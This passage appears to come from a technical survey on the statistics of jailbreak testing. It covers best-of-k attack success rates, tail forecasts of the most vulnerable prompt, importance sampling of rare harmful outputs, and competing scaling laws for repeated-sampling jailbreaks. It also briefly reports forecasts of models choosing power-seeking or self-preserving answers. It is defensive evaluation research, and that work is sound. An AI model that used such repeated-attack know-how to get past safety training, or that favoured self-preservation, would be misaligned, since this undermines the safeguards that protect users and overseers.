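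There are also arguments for smoothness. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) defends it as realistic on the grounds that small edits usually change next-token probabilities only modestly. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove a form of it for a broad class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They show that for any tolerance, some share of the prompt's tokens can change without moving the next-token probabilities by more than that tolerance, as long as the last token stays the same. When they changed a single symbol in a string of 190 zeros, none of the models they tested changed its prediction.

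These results apply to the next token, but a judge scores the whole response. If rewording a prompt shifts the probabilities at each step by up to 0.002, then over 500 tokens the shifts can add up to 1. The theorem also guarantees only that, for each model, some share of the tokens can be changed safely, and that share could be tiny. Changing one word can turn a harmless ten-word request into a harmful one.

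A tester could instead build a model with a proven upper limit on L. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) tried this with a transformer of 145 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. With a proven limit below 10, the model predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a proven limit of 10^264. The model's actual sensitivity may be far lower, but a guarantee has to use the proven limit. If that limit applied to harm scores, a margin of 0.1 would require every possible prompt to be within a distance of 10^−265 of a tested one.

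## Predicting results for more attempts than were run

Testers often need to predict results for far more attempts than they can run. An evaluation typically contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). The unbiased best-of-k estimator works only when k is no larger than the number of attempts made at each prompt, and no distribution-free method gives a useful upper limit on the true worst case. Forecasts beyond the data therefore require an assumption, usually about how success probabilities vary from prompt to prompt.

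### What 100 attempts leave open

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 200 prompts, and at least one attempt succeeds on 160 of them. The other 40 prompts (20%) have a per-attempt success probability of either 0 or 0.00001.

The difference hardly matters for ASR@100. If the probability is 0.00001, 100 attempts at such a prompt produce a success 0.1% of the time, which adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. With a million attempts per prompt, it adds 20 points, because nearly all of the 40 prompts would then have a success. The tester can't tell from the test which case applies, because even if the probability is 0.00001, all 4,000 attempts at these prompts fail 96% of the time. McDiarmid's 9.6-point margin for 200 prompts is valid in both cases, but only for ASR@100.

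Testing more prompts doesn't remove the problem. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that for every k above n, two distributions of success probabilities can give the same pattern of results in n attempts per prompt but different values of ASR@k. Even with unlimited prompts, a tester who made n attempts at each could not tell the two distributions apart.

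Some limits do hold for every distribution. Call a prompt unbroken if every attempt at it has failed, and let R(k) be the expected share of unbroken prompts after k attempts, which is 1 − ASR@k. For k above n,

R(n)^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ R(n).

The upper limit holds because extra attempts can only break more prompts. The lower limit is the value of R(k) when all prompts are equally vulnerable, and differences between prompts can only raise it. If 40 of 200 independently drawn prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts, the exact binomial interval for R(100) is 14.7% to 26.2%, which gives these limits:

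| Attempts per prompt | 95% limits on the best-of-k success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 73.8% to 85.3% |
| 200 | 73.8% to 97.8% |
| 1,000 | 73.8% to almost exactly 100% |

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the width of the interval. Singh and Singh call these limits deliberately conservative, because they use only the number of prompts without a success. Using the full success counts can narrow the range considerably. Singh and Singh tested this on public data with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They calculated the possible range for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given 16 attempts at each of an unlimited number of problems. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible share was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the range on one mathematics benchmark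 shrank to about 3% of the share. Extrapolation can therefore be quite safe for some distributions, but a tester with a few hundred prompts has much less information than this calculation assumes.

### Fitting a tail

Extreme value theory supplies the most common assumption about maxima. Take the largest of n independent draws, and shift and rescale it as n grows. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if its distribution settles down to a limit that isn't a single point, that limit has one of three shapes:

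| Limiting shape | Upper tail of the original distribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | falls slowly, like a power law, with no upper limit | Pareto distribution |
| Gumbel | typically falls about exponentially or faster | Gaussian distribution |
| Reversed Weibull | ends at a finite upper limit | uniform scores |

One formula covers all three. For large n, the chance that the maximum is at most x is approximately

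exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)),

where μ sets the location and σ the spread. The shape parameter ξ is positive for Fréchet and negative for reversed Weibull. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)). Its variance is π²σ²/6. For Gaussian draws σ is about 1/√(2 ln n), which gives the variance of π²/(12 ln n) quoted earlier for the largest Gaussian score.

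Fitting a tail means choosing the parameters that best match the highest observations, then using the fitted curve to predict how often still higher values will occur. The theorem doesn't specify how large the sample must be for the limiting shape to be accurate. The fitted tail also can't reveal a separate, rarer kind of failure, like the one that distinguished model B from model A, because it describes only the kinds of score in the sample.

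A forecaster cannot fit a tail to 0-or-1 verdicts when every attempt has failed, because 1,000 failed attempts give only identical zeros. The forecaster needs a quantity that varies continuously, such as each prompt's success probability.

### Forecasting the most vulnerable prompt

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast the highest per-attempt success probability among n future prompts from a smaller set of tested ones. Their method has three steps:

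1. Estimate the success probability p of each tested prompt and convert it to the score −ln(−ln p). As p goes from 0 to 1, this score runs from minus infinity to infinity, so it has no upper limit.
2. Assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. The share of prompts scoring above x then falls exponentially as x rises, so its logarithm follows a straight line. Fit that line to the ten highest scores.
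3. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the most vulnerable prompt by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives the most vulnerable prompt a success probability of 10^−6 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^−2.67 (0.2%) among 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) among 100,000.

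The main test used 100,000 prompts, written by a language model, for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents, and ran them on two Claude models and their base versions. Success meant giving one fixed answer, because the probability of that answer can be computed without sampling. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest success probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline assumed that −ln p, where p is a prompt's success probability, has a log-normal distribution, and fitted that distribution to all the prompts in the smaller set.

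| | Gumbel tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

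Increasing the number of tested prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error of forecasts about 10,000 prompts from 2.2 powers of ten to 1.3. The method tends to overestimate, which is safer for a developer than underestimating, but about a third of its forecasts would still have given false reassurance.

In a more realistic check, they sampled 100 or 500 responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest success probability would exceed 0.5. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

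The evidence supports using the method to decide which risks to investigate further, but not treating its forecasts as guarantees. The argument for the Gumbel shape is an analogy with how models improve during training. The straight line never levels off, so if it slopes at all, the method eventually predicts a prompt that almost always succeeds, even for a model that has no such prompt. The forecasts have no error margins and depend on only ten observations. They also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model.

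### Measuring rare responses with a modified model

These forecasts require success probabilities that are often too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues needed more than three million responses per model to try each of their harmful requests 10,000 times. To estimate each request's probability with fewer responses, they propose importance sampling, in which they sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then correct for the modification.

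Each sampled response gets a weight w, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. With verdicts h of 0 or 1, the estimate from n responses is

(w_1h_1 + … + w_nh_n)/n.

The estimate's expected value is the original model's success probability if the modified model can produce every response the original can. Suppose that harmful responses to a request make up 1 in 10,000 of the original model's responses and 1 in 10 of the modified model's, and that each has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 responses from the modified model contains about 50 harmful ones, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. A sample of 500 from the original model would contain no harmful responses 95% of the time.

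In experiments on five models, the method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could make this comparison only for requests where at least one of 10,000 directly sampled responses succeeded, so the comparison doesn't verify their smallest estimates. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors carry over into its estimates.

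McDiarmid's inequality can give a useless bound for this estimate, even though the estimate is an average. If W is the largest possible weight, replacing one response can change the estimate by up to W/n. The two-sided 95% margin is therefore W times the usual margin for an average, or 0.061 × W for 500 responses. Even when W is 1, this margin is far too wide for estimating a probability of 0.0001, and once W exceeds 16, it is wider than the entire range from 0 to 1.

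Much larger weights are possible because the ratios for successive tokens multiply. If the original model makes each of 500 tokens just 5% more likely than the modified model does, the weight is about 40 billion. Such a response may almost never occur, but McDiarmid's constants have to allow for it. To control the weights, Angell and colleagues mix the original model's token probabilities into the modified model's, and switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. With an equal mix, no token's ratio can exceed 2, so switching after five tokens would cap the weight at 32. The margin for 500 responses would still be 1.9.

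Large weights are also a practical problem. If the modified model rarely produces one kind of harmful response that the original model gives, most samples will miss that kind. The estimate will then usually be too low, and it would be impossible to tell this from the observed weights.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the risk from unseen prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a success probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and the formula gave good predictions for the remaining 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Predicting results for entirely new requests is probably harder.

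### Forecasting the best-of-k success rate

A forecast of ASR@k for large k depends on the most resistant prompts, because these are the ones still unbroken. The simplest method is to plot the success rate for small k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through the points. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several statistical flaws in this method. The estimates for different k come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some are much noisier than others. The line may also fit a pattern that doesn't hold at larger k. Suppose the unbroken share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten, and a line through those two points predicts 0.5% at 1,000. The actual share is 5.1%, and almost all of it comes from the second term, which shrinks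 much more slowly than the first.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the success probabilities. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same assumption to jailbreaking in a method called SABER. A Beta distribution has two positive parameters, α and β, and a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The parameter α controls how many prompts have success probabilities close to zero. From this assumption, they derive how fast the unbroken share falls:

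1. A prompt with success probability p is unbroken after N independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. The expected unbroken share is the average of this quantity over the Beta distribution.
2. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N gives another Beta-type expression, with β + N in place of β. The average is therefore the ratio of the two normalizing constants, which is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N). The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers.
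3. For large N, the ratio Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α). If α = 1, for example, it is exactly 1/(β + N).

The share of prompts never broken in N attempts is therefore approximately C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). The unbroken prompts are roughly those with a success probability below 1/N, and under a Beta distribution their share is roughly proportional to (1/N)^α.

SABER estimates α from the success counts in n attempts per prompt. It then multiplies the observed unbroken share by (n/N)^α to forecast the share after N attempts. With α = 0.4, an unbroken share of 40% after 100 attempts would shrink to 16% after 1,000.

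Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, using 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per prompt in each combination to measure ASR@1000 accurately, then forecast it from random subsets of 100 attempts. SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that puts each prompt's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N. The baseline is weak because it predicts zero at every N for any prompt with no successes in 100 attempts. Still, SABER's error is impressively small for a tenfold extrapolation.

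The forecast was too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, and the largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is dangerous in a safety test because it makes a model look safer than it is. In their goodness-of-fit tests, nine combinations were compatible with a Beta distribution, one was marginal and two failed. The two that failed had more prompts with observed rates near 0 or 1 than a Beta distribution predicts.

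In an extreme case from Singh and Singh's data, one problem on a mathematics benchmark had a success rate of 0.13% and the other 126 were all above 20%. The smooth Beta curve understated the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85, but the absolute error was small because that share was only about 0.2%.

Prompts that can never succeed are a more serious problem, because a Beta distribution gives every prompt a positive success probability, so its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of prompts is unbreakable and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. But in the example with 40 unbroken prompts, 100 attempts per prompt aren't enough to tell reliably whether π is 20% or zero.

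### The dispute over the power law

If the unbroken share is proportional to N^(−α), it follows a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Two 2024 studies, one on mathematics and coding problems and the other on jailbreaking, found approximately this pattern, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The pattern seemed odd because the chance that one prompt remains unbroken after k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law.

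"How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?" confirmed that each prompt's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across prompts falls more slowly because the remaining prompts are increasingly resistant. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of per-attempt success probabilities p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. A Beta distribution satisfies this with b equal to its first shape parameter, α. In the jailbreaking data, the unbroken share for Llama 3 8B fell faster than a power law. Every prompt was broken within the attempt budget, so there was no group of extremely resistant prompts to slow the fall.

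Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the curve can change form when an attack is strong relative to a model's safety training. They start from the most resistant prompts. If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the unbroken share falls as a power law. If even the safest prompt has some minimum success probability, the share falls as

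C × k^(−ν) × exp(−μk),

where exp(−μ) is the highest per-attempt probability of a safe response. With μ = 0.001, the exponential factor reduces the share to 37% of the power-law value after 1,000 attempts and to 0.005% of it after 10,000. Their curves for a stronger model under attack stayed close to a power law, while those for Llama-3.2-3B bent downwards.

Biroli (2026) disputes both descriptions in *Escaping Alignment*. In the measured curves, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, without levelling off. Biroli proposes that success probabilities across prompts are approximately log-normal. This distribution has fewer extremely resistant prompts than a Beta distribution and makes the exponent rise slowly without limit. Jones and colleagues' baseline differs in assuming that −ln p, rather than p, is log-normal.

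A Beta distribution's exponent is approximately αN/(N + β), which also rises until N is much larger than β, so a rising exponent alone doesn't rule it out. Forecasts provide stronger evidence. Biroli fitted each law to results for up to 100 variations of 400 prompts and compared its predictions with results for up to 10,000 variations. On two Qwen models, the log-normal law's error in the unbroken share was 0.09 powers of ten, or about 23%. The Beta law's errors were 0.22 and 0.29 powers of ten, or about 66% and 95%. The log-normal law also did better on prompts left out of the fit.

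Biroli attributes the exponential bend to the limited number of prompts. The average over a finite set is a sum of exponentials, and once only the most resistant prompt is likely to remain, the curve follows that prompt's exponential. The bend came later in larger random subsets of the data, as this explanation predicts. The same effect may plausibly explain Halder and colleagues' result, but Biroli did not rerun their experiments. A population of prompts could also still have a minimum success probability.

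Judge errors affect all these curves. A human audit of responses from the smaller Qwen model found that only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful. Such false flags can, with enough attempts, make a prompt count as broken even if it never produces a harmful response. With a stricter judge, 79% of whose flags were correct, the log-normal law kept its advantage and up to 43 of the 400 prompts remained unbroken.

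Current evidence favours the log-normal law over a fixed power law for long extrapolations, but it comes from one benchmark and two fairly small models. The choice of law can make little practical difference. For the smaller Qwen model, the log-normal and Beta forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only once the share of unbroken prompts was below 0.1%, so their predicted success rates differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Whether 20% of prompts are unbreakable could make a much larger difference.

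Adding prompts without adding attempts per prompt can't settle the dispute. Singh and Singh construct two distributions that give identical results for up to 64 attempts per prompt, although one leads to a power law and the other eventually to an exponential. Kazdan and colleagues recommend concentrating attempts on the prompts with the fewest successes. If each attempt on the 40 unbroken prompts succeeds with probability 0.00001, about 300,000 further attempts across them would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Spreading attempts evenly over all 200 prompts would take 1.5 million to reach the same chance. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 responses would produce about three false successes in those 300,000 attempts, so a person would have to check every flagged response.
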